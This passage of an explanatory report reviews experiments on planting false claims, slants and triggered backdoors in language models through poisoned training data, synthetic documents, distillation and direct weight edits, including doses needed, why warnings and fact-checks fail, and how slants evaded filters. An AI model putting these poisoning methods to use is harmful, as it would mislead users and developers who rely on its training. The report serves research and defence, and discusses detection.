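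| Alber and colleagues | Medical misinformation | 0.001% | – | Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | One company over a rival, no trigger | 0.001% | 520,000 | Preference rose by 11.2 points, and by 2.3 after fine-tuning |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | One company over a rival, no trigger | 0.1% | 52 million | Preference rose by 19.0 points, and by 2.6 after fine-tuning |
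| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.0035% | 420,000 | Attack succeeded before post-training |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.00016% | 420,000 | Attack succeeded before post-training |

"Succeeded" has a different meaning for the attack with the smallest share in the table, which uses a trigger. When the trigger appears, the model produces gibberish, which is a complete change in its behaviour. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, preferences moved by at most 21 points, and the models still favoured the other company in more than a quarter of the tests.

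Zhang and colleagues tested doses below 0.1% only for their gibberish attack. It clearly worked at 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, but not clearly at a tenth of that dose. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, and worked with 420,000 tokens. Both results suggest a similar threshold for planting gibberish, in the hundreds of thousands of tokens. No comparable threshold has emerged for false claims. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the preference was already 3 points higher at the lowest dose, about 26,000 tokens in their smallest model, and it grew gradually as the dose increased.

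### Whether the number or the share matters

Souly and colleagues' results are good evidence that the success of an attack with a trigger depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. If the same were true of false claims, large models would be no safer than small ones, and adding more data would not reduce the effect of the false documents.

Graf and colleagues' figures allow a rough check, although the group did not analyse them this way. Their larger models trained on more text, so the same share meant more planted tokens in a larger model. Some runs therefore had nearly the same number of planted tokens although their shares differed tenfold. The table pairs these runs.

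| Planted tokens | Parameters | Share of training data | Increase before fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1% | 20.1 |
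| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 |

In three of the four pairs, the increases differ by less than two points. But when the share stays at 0.001%, the increase grows from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Before fine-tuning, a preference between companies also seems to follow the number of planted tokens more closely than their share.

This check has two weaknesses. Model size changes along with the amount of text, and larger models may learn more from each comment, which could hide a real effect of dilution. The unpoisoned models also had almost no preference between the companies, so shifting their preference was easier than making a model deny a well-known fact would be.

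For contested facts, the false documents' share of the text about that fact probably matters more than their number or their share of the whole corpus, as Krestnikov's experiments with contradictory text suggest. If so, the effect of a larger corpus depends on the subject. If 1,000 documents state a fact correctly and the developer moves to a corpus ten times as large, there may be 10,000 correct documents, and an attacker would need ten times as many false ones to keep the same balance. But if nobody else writes about the subject, as may happen with an obscure company or a little-known official, the larger corpus adds no competing text, and a fixed number of false documents may be enough, much as with a trigger.

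Experiments on models that have already been trained offer some further evidence. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and varied the number of documents about each. The model treated the facts as true in 8% of tests with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. Most of the increase came with the first 100 documents, and even with 500, twice the well-known figure of 250, the model did not treat the facts as true in about two thirds of tests. However, Qwen3-8B had already learned from a great deal of true text, so these results may not apply to false documents mixed into pretraining data.

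*Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of continued pretraining, also reports that a higher ratio of poisoned text steadily moved answers from correct to false. This result does not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters more, since a higher ratio also means more poisoned text in a run of a given length. The same exposure changed answers about some facts but not others, and individual answers tended to flip abruptly instead of drifting. There may therefore be no single number of documents needed to plant a false claim, even for one model.

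A better test would keep the false documents fixed and vary the amount of true text about the same fact. None of the four pretraining studies did this, but Zhang and colleagues planned to release their trained models, which might allow an easier approximation. Their 50 false comparisons range from the height of Mount Everest to whether Yahoo handles more daily searches than Google. Researchers could count how often the training data states each fact correctly and check whether the models' answers shifted least on the facts stated correctly most often.

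## Experiments that retrain a finished model

Researchers can vary the balance of true and false text by retraining a finished model on a small set of documents. This takes less computing power than training a new model, and a single graphics processor is sometimes enough. Tian and Rizoiu used this method with posts about bushfires. Developers do much the same when they update a model with recent text. Because the finished model has usually learned the correct fact already, these experiments also test how easily later false text displaces it.

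The drawback is that the new documents all come at the end of training, and many concern the same claim. This makes a dose in these experiments hard to compare with the same share of a pretraining corpus, where the false text would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

### True and false statements in competition

*Layer of Truth*, a 2026 preprint from the National University of Singapore, comes close to the test missing from the pretraining studies because it varies the balance of true and false statements about the same facts. The researchers chose 52 questions with settled answers and gave each a plausible wrong answer. For example, they replaced the cheetah with the tiger as the fastest animal, and Paris with Marseille as the capital of France. They restated the answers in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and academic prose, and trained Qwen2.5 models with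 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these texts.

The training text contained only statements about these 52 questions, so a ratio of 10% means that one in ten of those statements was false. This is very different from a tenth of ordinary web text being false.

The researchers then sorted the models' answers into true, false and ambiguous. The table's last column gives the average log-probability of the true answer's first token minus that of the false answer's, so a negative number means the false answer's first token was more likely on average.

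| False statements in the training text | Answers that gave the planted falsehood, all models | Average preference for the truth, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | -1.5 |
| 90% | 55–64% | -4.5 |
| 100% | 55–64% | -7.3 |

The preprint's abstract says that more than 55% of answers flipped at ratios from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support that figure only for 90% and 100%. At 50%, about three answers in ten were false and roughly another 25 to 35% were ambiguous. True answers were therefore probably still slightly more common than false ones, apparently because of the models' earlier knowledge. The ambiguous share hardly changed as the ratio rose, so the falsehoods mostly replaced correct answers instead of making the models less certain.

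When every statement was false, preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps. The researchers estimated this as roughly 100,000 tokens, but their settings allowed up to 1,024 tokens per step, so the real number could be ten times higher. Common and concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. This is hard to reconcile with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models know frequently mentioned facts best, but 52 questions are too few to settle the matter.

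The abstract also says, too generously, that the models' overall performance did not degrade. Scores fell sharply on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, but much less for control models given the same amount of further training without the false statements. On two other tests, one of truthfulness and one of alignment with human preferences, six of eight comparisons showed no significant change. A developer who relied on the truthfulness test could have missed the planted errors.

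The models' prose also deteriorated. Early in training, a model that had learned the wrong atomic number for helium explained that helium has four protons. Much later in training, another model was asked to explain its arithmetic and repeated "5 × 6 = 25" ten times. Any developer would notice such repetition, but it probably results from training on so few subjects for so long. False statements mixed into an update with more varied data might not damage the prose.

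### Where the change appears inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 36 of them in the 3-billion-parameter model. Each layer receives a long list of numbers for every token, adjusts it and passes it to the next layer. The model converts only the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token, but researchers can convert an earlier layer's list in the same way to see which answer is already most probable there. This technique is called the logit lens.

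At ratios of 50% and above, the preference for the false answer emerged mainly in the last third of the layers. On the question about the fastest animal, a heavily poisoned model still slightly favoured the cheetah up to about layer 26, then switched to the tiger and finished at -11.5. Early in its training, the same model had finished at about +4.5. On this question at least, some trace of the correct fact seems to have survived in the earlier layers.

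The averages are harder to interpret because in the middle layers they were close to zero whether the model ended up right or wrong, and individual questions differed widely. The logit lens may detect little of any answer before the later layers, so it cannot show that the damage is confined to those layers.

The researchers therefore also used patching. They ran the same question through a clean model and a poisoned one, copied the clean model's list of numbers at one layer into the poisoned model, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the poisoned model then preferred the true answer, they counted the fact as rescued. At best, patching rescued 56.8% of the poisoned preferences. It worked best in layers 29 to 36 of the 3-billion-parameter model. It was least effective where the poisoned model preferred the falsehood most strongly.

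Patching layers near the end of the model nearly copies the clean model's answer into the poisoned one, so its success there is not strong evidence that those layers store the false fact. It is more surprising that patching failed to restore so many facts. Patching is also more a diagnostic method than a repair, because it requires a clean copy of the model, which a developer could use instead.

### Documents written as if a false claim were true

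*Layer of Truth* planted one-word errors. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) planted more elaborate claims by training a model on machine-written documents. They wanted a tool for safety research that could, for example, replace a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with errors. They reported that the method planted all but the most implausible claims.

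Readers can't easily tell from the labels how implausible a claim must be to fail. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reuses three claims that the group had classed as egregiously false. One is that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, which many readers would accept. Another is that the result of a mathematical expression depends on one's location.

Slocum and colleagues, whose work on the cake temperature used the same method, examined plausibility more systematically. They implanted 24 claims of four kinds, one at a time:

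- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- earlier events that the training data contradicts, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

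The retrained models adopted most of the claims that did not contradict basic knowledge, and they kept asserting them when challenged. The result for recent events is less impressive than it looks because many of the true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, were surprising, so the unaltered model already treated the false version as more plausible. The unaltered model also declined to answer about half the questions on these events, compared with 20% for the retrained models, and the group scored only the questions that were answered.

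The model's probabilities before training were a fairly good guide to which claims would take hold. The group gave the unaltered model a choice between the true and false answers and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. Across the 24 claims, this measure accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well. A developer could therefore use the first measure to estimate which facts are most vulnerable before any attack.

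### Whether the model is only repeating the claim

A model trained on thousands of documents about one claim might have only learned to recite it. Slocum and colleagues checked this by telling an unaltered model to pretend the claim was true. That model did well on direct questions but poorly when told to examine its own reasoning. The retrained models usually kept to the claim in both cases. They also kept to it in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English. *Layer of Truth* found weaker transfer across languages. Poisoning reduced the number of correct answers to questions in Russian, but more of the errors were ambiguous answers than in English.

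More reasoning did not help either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions. Letting it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one response, it acknowledged the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still chose 450°F.

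Across several families of open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the implanted claims held at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones. The method also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models when the group used invented conversations instead of documents, and it worked best on the largest. These models are now old, so the finding may not extend to current systems, which reason for far longer.

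Sutradhar and Roger obtained similar results with a milder challenge. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B on one false claim each, using 10,000 documents per claim. In the test conversations, a user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative sources disagreed. The copies kept to their claims more often than a model that had learned to accept any false fact in its prompt. But the studies by Wang, Slocum and Sutradhar share contributors and a method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies.

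It is also unclear how much such tests measure. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that measurement is the main problem with this research. On this view, a model has a collection of tendencies that resemble belief, rather than a clear belief that anyone could check. The model with the altered law of gravity fits this view, since it treated the law differently depending on the task.

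### The amount and kind of text that implants a claim

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a claim to measure how many were needed to implant it. Models usually began to favor the planted version between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Additional documents helped implant less plausible claims. This range is far above the 250 documents that planted a trigger in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, and it is consistent with Sutradhar and Roger's weak results from 500 documents per fact.

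When the researchers repeated a smaller set of documents to keep the amount of training constant, the model learned the more plausible claims about as well. But for one claim that contradicted basic knowledge, cutting the set from 40,000 distinct documents to 2,000 reduced the share of answers that supported the claim from 80% to 50%.

When the documents only paraphrased a single description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions, but relied on it less when working out something else. Adding more kinds of document made the model use it more in this indirect way and hardly changed the direct answers. A tester who asks only about the fact itself therefore could not tell how much the model relies on it when answering other questions.

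Slocum and colleagues found little sign that models learn more from sources that look reliable. They rewrote their documents to attribute the claim to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, and the results were about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat, but that change also made the documents more generic. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another mattered more. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that consistent errors are harder to overcome than random ones.

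### Training on documents labelled as false

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, warnings did not reliably stop a model from treating false claims in its training documents as true. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened the effect of training for claims that contradict basic knowledge, but made little or no difference for more plausible claims.

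The model could understand the notices, because when the researchers showed it a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, it easily recognised that the contents were false. But next-token training apparently did not use that ability. The model still had to predict thousands of sentences that presented the claim as true, and a notice at the top did little to change what it learned from them.

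Telling the model to pretend worked much better, but only in conversations. The group trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer gave the false answers. The group suggests that the training changed how the model plays a role, not how it normally answers. Putting the same instruction in ordinary documents weakened the effect but did not prevent it, and ordinary web pages contain no such instruction.

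These experiments suggest that attaching a warning to a false document is a poor substitute for removing it. They do not show that articles debunking a falsehood make models repeat it, because the labelled documents argued for the claim throughout, whereas a fact-checker usually explains why a claim is wrong.

### Whether an implanted claim looks like ordinary knowledge

A model's answers may not show how it represents a claim internally, so Slocum and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers. They trained a probe using true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the planted claims. Except for the most implausible claims, the probe usually classified the planted version as true and the real fact as false.

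This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe can classify a claim as true even when the claim is not firmly established in the model. The same reversal occurred when the researchers put the false fact in the prompt without retraining the model, and models readily abandoned facts supplied that way in a debate.

The group also tried a stricter test. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and included in the test 20 facts on which they had not trained the model. They fitted a probe to 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe picked out most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

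The claims that the probe detected may still function as knowledge, because the probe may have responded to traces of the synthetic documents' style. Those documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. No probe of this simple type could reliably separate the claims it missed from facts the model had learned normally, though a more complicated detector might.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs that a model registers a claim as false while it answers. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique related to the logit lens, to count how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the middle layers. A model retrained on one false claim showed few such signs for that claim but did show them for other false claims. It had apparently learned a specific error without losing its general ability to register falsehoods.

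### Effects on subjects outside the planted claim

Another of Sutradhar and Roger's tests gave a less reassuring result. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional. The list included real entities, well-known fictional ones such as Hogwarts, and names that the researchers had made up, such as a substance called orrenite. They calculated

reality separation = average probability of "real" for 24 real entities - average probability of "real" for 24 fictional entities

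A score of 1 means the model separates real entities from invented ones perfectly, and 0 means it does not separate them at all. The models retrained on a single false claim lost much of this ability. Their accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics did not change beyond noise.

The amount of falsehood in the training data probably does not explain this damage. The model that had learned to accept false facts given in its prompt was trained on documents about thousands of false facts, yet it kept most of its ability to tell real facts from invented ones. Its training data covered many subjects and also included true facts and ordinary instructions. Training on a single subject may therefore do more damage than the amount of falsehood, although the two kinds of training differed in several other ways.

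Narrow training can also make a model bring up the subject where it does not belong. One false claim that Slocum and colleagues used was that the drug Relyvrio had done well in trials and won unanimous approval in the United States. In fact, the approval was controversial and the drug was later withdrawn. After training on that claim alone, a model might mention Relyvrio when a user asked how regulators assess drugs for rare diseases. Adding an equal number of ordinary web pages to the training data reduced such mentions but did not eliminate them.

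### Training data that states nothing false about the target

If narrow training affects unrelated answers, an attacker may not need to state the false claim. Studies of training on opinions give some indication of how far such changes spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, then tested them on political questions, questions about broader views of the world, and a task that measures gender bias. The political shift weakened as the questions moved further from the training conversations, but the training still influenced behaviour on the gender-bias task.

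In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, although the training data contained no claim about telegraphs. The model probably learned to write like a person of that period because that made the old names easiest to predict, and this carried over to its answers on other subjects.

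This does not mean that training on any small set of facts can change a model's answers about any other fact. Old bird names are all associated with the same era, but a miscellaneous set of names might have no common association. An attacker would have to find harmless data that a model associates with the desired error, and would not know in advance how the model would generalise.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can pick up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. The researchers gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait, then trained a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student acquired the trait too.

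The transfer did not occur when teacher and student came from different base models. The numbers therefore seem to have shifted a student with similar weights towards the teacher, rather than containing information that any model could learn. This limits what an outsider can do, since random number sequences from one company's model should not affect another's. The risk is greater when a developer trains a new model on text from an altered copy of the same base model. The experiment also tested a preference for owls rather than a factual claim, so it does not establish that a specific false statement would transfer equally well.

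### A slant passed from a teacher to its student

Developers often train a smaller model (the student) on the answers of a larger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. The student is cheaper to run than the teacher and performs better than it would if trained from scratch. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a bias that an attacker plants in the teacher can pass to the student when the attacker has no access to the student's training.

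In the attack scenario, a company buys example conversations from a vendor, and a few of the vendor's contractors submit slanted ones. The attacker adds examples only once, during the teacher model's supervised fine-tuning, and does not know the design of the teacher or the student model. The planted slants included advertisements, links to fraudulent sites, altered narratives and insecure code. In one example, a customer complains about a glass that broke and cut their feet. The student summarises the complaint accurately, then recommends buying from a shop called Gibble instead.

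Chaudhari and colleagues first limited the slant to a single task. With 25 slanted examples, or 0.25% of the teacher's fine-tuning data, the teacher gave slanted responses 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%. The student's rate may have been higher because it trained on more slanted examples than the teacher did, since most of the teacher's answers to that task would have been slanted.

They also tried to spread the slant to as many tasks as possible. On tasks that did not appear in the distillation data, the student gave slanted responses 6.0 to 29.2 times as often as the teacher. (The paper's introduction gives the lower figure as 5.7.) These ratios do not measure how common the slant was. A student with a ratio of 29.2 might show it in nearly every response or in only a few per cent.

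Still, in the case with the largest ratio, the teacher can have given slanted responses at most about 3.4% of the time (100 divided by 29.2), because the student's rate cannot exceed 100%. An inspector who read 30 of the teacher's responses to those tasks would have expected to find at most about one slanted response. A company could approve a teacher after a reasonable inspection and then produce a much more slanted student.

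The attack depends on some knowledge of how the student's developer will use the teacher. Chaudhari and colleagues let the attacker draw sample questions from the kinds of tasks the developer would later use for distillation, though not necessarily the same questions. An attacker who guessed the wrong tasks might have less influence. Most of the slants are also additions to otherwise normal answers, which may be easier to plant than a denial of something the model has learned well.

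Unlike Cloud and colleagues' number sequences, the student's training data visibly contains the teacher's slanted answers, so a developer could in principle find them. The filters and automated raters that Chaudhari and colleagues tried did not reliably find them, partly because a recommendation to shop elsewhere looks like normal advice.

### Why checking each document for truth is not enough

A reliable truth check would stop many of the attacks in this section. It would reject the statements that Marseille is the capital of France and that cakes bake at 450°F. Getting a finished model to accept a claim seems to take thousands of documents, so the check would mainly have to reduce their number rather than catch every one.

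The check would be weakest for the claims that are easiest to implant, such as false reports about events that happened after the model's training data ended. The model has little information that contradicts such a report, and another model of the same age has little to check it against. The checker would need current and trustworthy sources. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that if the checker only attached a warning and left the document in the training data, the model could still learn to treat a plausible claim as true.

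Other data would pass even a perfect fact-check. A sequence of numbers is neither true nor false, and a shop recommendation can contain no false statements. The old bird names were once standard, so a checker might reasonably accept each one as historical. The problem comes from what the examples have in common, so checking them one at a time would not reveal it.

Developers could check documents as a group for an unusual concentration on one era, company or claim. This check might have revealed the bird names, but not the preference for owls. For model-written text, recording which model produced it and whether anyone had altered that model beforehand would help. Cloud and colleagues' results suggest paying particular attention to text from the same base model that the developer is about to train.

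## Experiments on news summaries and briefings

In most of the tests described so far, researchers ask a model about the altered fact or give it a task that depends on that fact. Someone preparing a news story usually asks for something looser, such as a summary of events or a two-sentence brief, without specifying which facts to include. A planted claim can then appear in copy where nobody expected it. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a false story that had circulated on social media.

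### Arson claims about the Australian bushfires

On 6 January 2020, police in New South Wales published figures on that season's bushfires. Since 8 November, they had taken legal action against 183 people, including those given cautions. They had charged only 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported these figures. One said 183 arsonists had been arrested in the state, and another said police had made over 180 arrests for arson.

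Tian and Rizoiu continued pretraining a small model on 256,000 tokens of text, of which 1.76% came from 100 short passages based on such posts. For comparison, they trained a matched control, a copy of the model that got the same training on the same amount of text, but with the false statements in those passages corrected and the passages in the same positions. They trained another copy on neutral background text.

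They repeated this with three random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of training), producing nine trained models. The paper's main text calls the original model Qwen3.5, but the appendix identifies it as Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The training data for all nine models also contained some true passages about police action, including the statement that 183 people faced some kind of legal action.

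Each model then answered 12 requests for summaries, interpretations, opinions or public briefings. None of the requests contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson. Two people labelled the answers without knowing how each model had been trained, and they agreed on whether each answer asserted that people had been arrested for arson. Answers that mentioned the claim only to deny it did not count as asserting it.

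| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Public briefings asserting them | Answers with a wrong number of people charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 7 of 9 | 17 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 0 of 9 | 18 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 36 |

The original model never made the claim. After training on the misleading posts, it made the claim 15 times, 13 of them in answer to the ten questions that did not mention arson, so users did not have to raise the subject to get the false story. Briefings included the claim much more often than the other kinds of answer, which included it in 8 of 27 cases. Perhaps a briefing on a police matter calls for the kind of fact that the posts stated, but the experiment did not test this.

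The 36 answers in each row come from only three trained models. Results varied widely among the three trained on the misleading posts, which made the claim in five, two and eight of their 12 answers. Still, in all three seeds, the model trained on the posts made the claim more often than both of its controls, which would happen only about once in 27 tries if the posts had no effect. The effect is therefore probably real, but the individual runs are consistent with a rate anywhere from a sixth to two thirds of answers.

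### Telling a planted claim from an ordinary error

A false news report written by a model is not in itself evidence of poisoning. Models make things up on their own, and people also use them to write false news on purpose. Neither requires any change to the training data. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) surveys the deliberate use.

In the bushfire study, ordinary errors were common even among the control models. When Tian and Rizoiu asked for a short news brief about the police update, none of the nine models gave the police figures correctly. One model trained on neutral text wrote that rescuers had taken 13 people from their homes, and another described the fire danger as moderate. Two of the models trained on corrected posts gave the number of people charged as 14 instead of 24. Of the three trained on misleading posts, one gave 13 arson arrests, one gave 183,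 and one gave a total number of fires without mentioning arson.

The last column of the table suggests that misinformation had little to do with the wrong numbers, since corrected posts led to as many of them as misleading posts did. A small model trained briefly on a subject may learn what kind of figure belongs in a sentence without learning the figure itself. The arrest claim was rare in both sets of controls, so the evidence that the misleading posts caused it is much stronger.

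A newsroom can't make this comparison, because it has no clean copy of its model. It could instead look for claims that recur in answers to many different questions, as the arrest claim did. Such repetition would be a reason to investigate but not proof that someone had tampered with the data, because ordinary errors repeat too. Models trained on the corrected posts often gave 14 as the number of people charged, and models also repeat popular misconceptions learned from ordinary web text.

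Searching for 183, the number in the posts, would be a poor way to find the false answers. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave that number, and others gave 133, 13 or 18. The search would miss more than half of the false answers, and it would flag any correct statement that 183 people faced legal action. Tian and Rizoiu compare this result to human memory, in which the gist of a story tends to outlast its exact figures. The comparison helps describe the result, but it doesn't explain why a language model should behave this way.

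### Which part of the posts carried the claim

The Facebook posts both inflated the number and turned charges and cautions into arrests. To separate these two changes, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that gave the number as either 24 or 183 and described the people as either facing charges for allegedly lighting fires deliberately or arrested for arson. They trained 15 models, using three seeds for each of the four combinations and for a neutral condition. Each model answered four questions written before the training and the 12 questions from the earlier experiment.

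| Training passages | Arrest claim, four new questions | Arrest claim, 12 earlier questions | Gave the number 183, four new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people, charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people, arson arrests | 7 of 12 (58.3%) | 14 of 36, and one unclear | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people, charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people, arson arrests | 8 of 12 (66.7%) | 16 of 36 | 5 of 12 |

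Whether models repeated the arson story depended almost entirely on the wording of the training passages. Models trained on passages with the inflated number learned the number, but they never asserted arrests unless the passages also said "arrests for arson". Models trained on the charges wording gave the correct account, that people were charged over alleged deliberately lit fires, in at least half of their answers to the new questions, while models trained on the arrest wording never did.

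A check on the number would therefore miss the error if a model correctly wrote "24 people" but said that police arrested them for arson. That error is fairly mild, because police often arrest the people they charge and many readers would not notice the difference, whereas "183 arsonists" gives a very wrong idea of how the fires started. The experiment is better evidence of which words a model picks up than of how badly those words would mislead a reader.

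The two wordings also differed in length, so they displaced different amounts of background text, which might explain a little of the effect. More surprisingly, even models trained on the correct number and wording rarely gave the full account, which included the number, the charges, their scope and that they were unproven. They did so in only one of 12 answers to the new questions and two of 36 to the earlier ones. Removing misinformation from the training data of a model this small would therefore not make its answers reliable.

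### How far the bushfire results extend

These results all concern one family of claims and one small base model with no post-training. News organisations are unlikely to use such a model as it stands. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference from the larger models in the pretraining experiments by Graf and colleagues, and it might also weaken the arson claim.

The dose was also large as a share of the text, at 1.76% of the tokens. The same share of Olmo 3's midtraining would be 1.76 billion tokens of misleading posts about a single subject. The result is more relevant to a company that further trains a small model on its own modest collection, such as an archive of articles or social media posts, where 100 bad passages could plausibly make up a percent or two. A smaller share might be enough. In a single run with 25 misleading passages, or 0.44% of the tokens, the model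 made the claim in six of 12 answers, compared with five in the corresponding run at the full dose. One run cannot establish how the effect depends on the dose.

Information in the prompt helped a good deal. Four further questions included an explanation of the difference between the police's legal categories. None of the 12 answers from the models trained on misleading posts contained an arrest claim, although three still gave a wrong number of charges and one invented extra legal categories. A drafting tool that puts the original police statement in the prompt may therefore avoid many of these errors. But the questions addressed the exact confusion that the posts had created, and a model might make less use of the same information if it were a small part of a long document.

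### Summaries that favour a chosen name

In *Spinning Language Models* (2021), written before most people had used a chatbot, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a summarising model to work normally on most articles but to slant its summary whenever an article mentioned a chosen name. They call this spinning. The name acts as a trigger, and because it appears in ordinary news, the attacker does not have to control what anyone types.

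An attacker who wanted to plant such a slant with examples alone would need many articles about the person, each with a well-written slanted summary. For a new politician or product, these may not exist. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov got round this by using an existing classifier, which rates text as positive or negative, to guide the training. They took ordinary pairs of articles and summaries, found a name that appeared in both, and replaced it with the trigger. The classifier then rated the model's summaries of the altered articles, and the training program adjusted the model's weights to make those ratings more positive. The program minimised a total penalty of the form

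penalty = αA + (1 − α)B + ¼[αC + (1 − α)D]

A is high when the model summarises ordinary articles badly, and B is high when a summary of an article with the trigger does not sound positive. C is high when the model summarises articles with the trigger badly. D discourages a positive slant in summaries of articles without the trigger. The number α, between 0 and 1, balances accuracy against slant, and the program set it automatically.

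The main test used BBC news articles and a model with 140 million parameters. The classifier rated 40.3% of the summaries as positive without the trigger, about the same as for the original model, and 65.3% with it. ROUGE-1, the usual measure of summary quality, counts how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. It fell only from 41.7 to 40.2 out of 100, which a developer might easily attribute to chance.

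One article described the industrial past of Livingston, a Scottish town with large heaps of waste from old shale mines. The original model's summary described it as a small town that was home to some of the country's last mining communities. The altered model's summary instead mentioned "a strong sense of optimism about the future". It scored higher on ROUGE-1, 37.3 against 32.1, because ROUGE-1 compares words and does not measure whether a summary is fair or true. Some other outputs were much cruder, such as a summary of a story about an escaped lion in which the model trained for positive sentiment called the animal "badass".

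This method requires control over the training process, not only the data. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also used the altered model to write slanted summaries, kept those that scored well for both accuracy and slant, and put them in a training dataset. They report that a clean model trained on such a dataset picks up the same slant. In similar, more recent experiments with more capable models, Chaudhari and colleagues found that a slant passed from a teacher model to its student.

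Later attacks on summarising models have changed more than tone. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, include attacks that distort facts and attacks that change how a summary represents groups of people. They tested nine models with between 2.5% and 50% of the training data poisoned, mainly to evaluate defences. Those are large shares for web text, but an outside supplier of a small set of example summaries might be able to reach the lower end.

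### PoisonGPT

In 2023, *PoisonGPT* described how Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They used ROME, a technique that edits a model's weights directly to replace one factual association with another. The experiment therefore did not involve poisoned training data, although people often cite it as an example. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, and in their demonstration it answered another question correctly.

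They then put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under the name EleuterAI, a misspelling of the real developer's name, EleutherAI. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not reveal that the model would give false information. Hugging Face disabled the page after the pair made the demonstration public.

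Huynh and Hardouin also compared the two models on ToxiGen, a test of how well models recognise toxic language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They took this as a sign that benchmarks would rarely detect such an edit. This is weak evidence, since a test about toxic language is unlikely to reveal an error about the moon landing. They were also promoting a product for proving where a model came from, which gave them a reason to stress the danger.

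The demonstration still shows that a newsroom that downloads an open model depends on everyone who has handled the weights, as well as on the original training data. But despite the words "fake news" in its title, the article shows a chatbot's answer to a history question. It gives no evidence about how often an edited claim would appear in a news report. The bushfire study measured this for a claim learned from data.

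### False premises in routine writing requests

Even a model with intact knowledge may pass on a falsehood if the request contains it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested this without altering any training data. They had a language model, Claude Opus, generate requests containing 300 false premises, then reviewed each one by hand. One request asked for a summary of Einstein's speech accepting the Nobel Prize for relativity, although he won it for work on the photoelectric effect.

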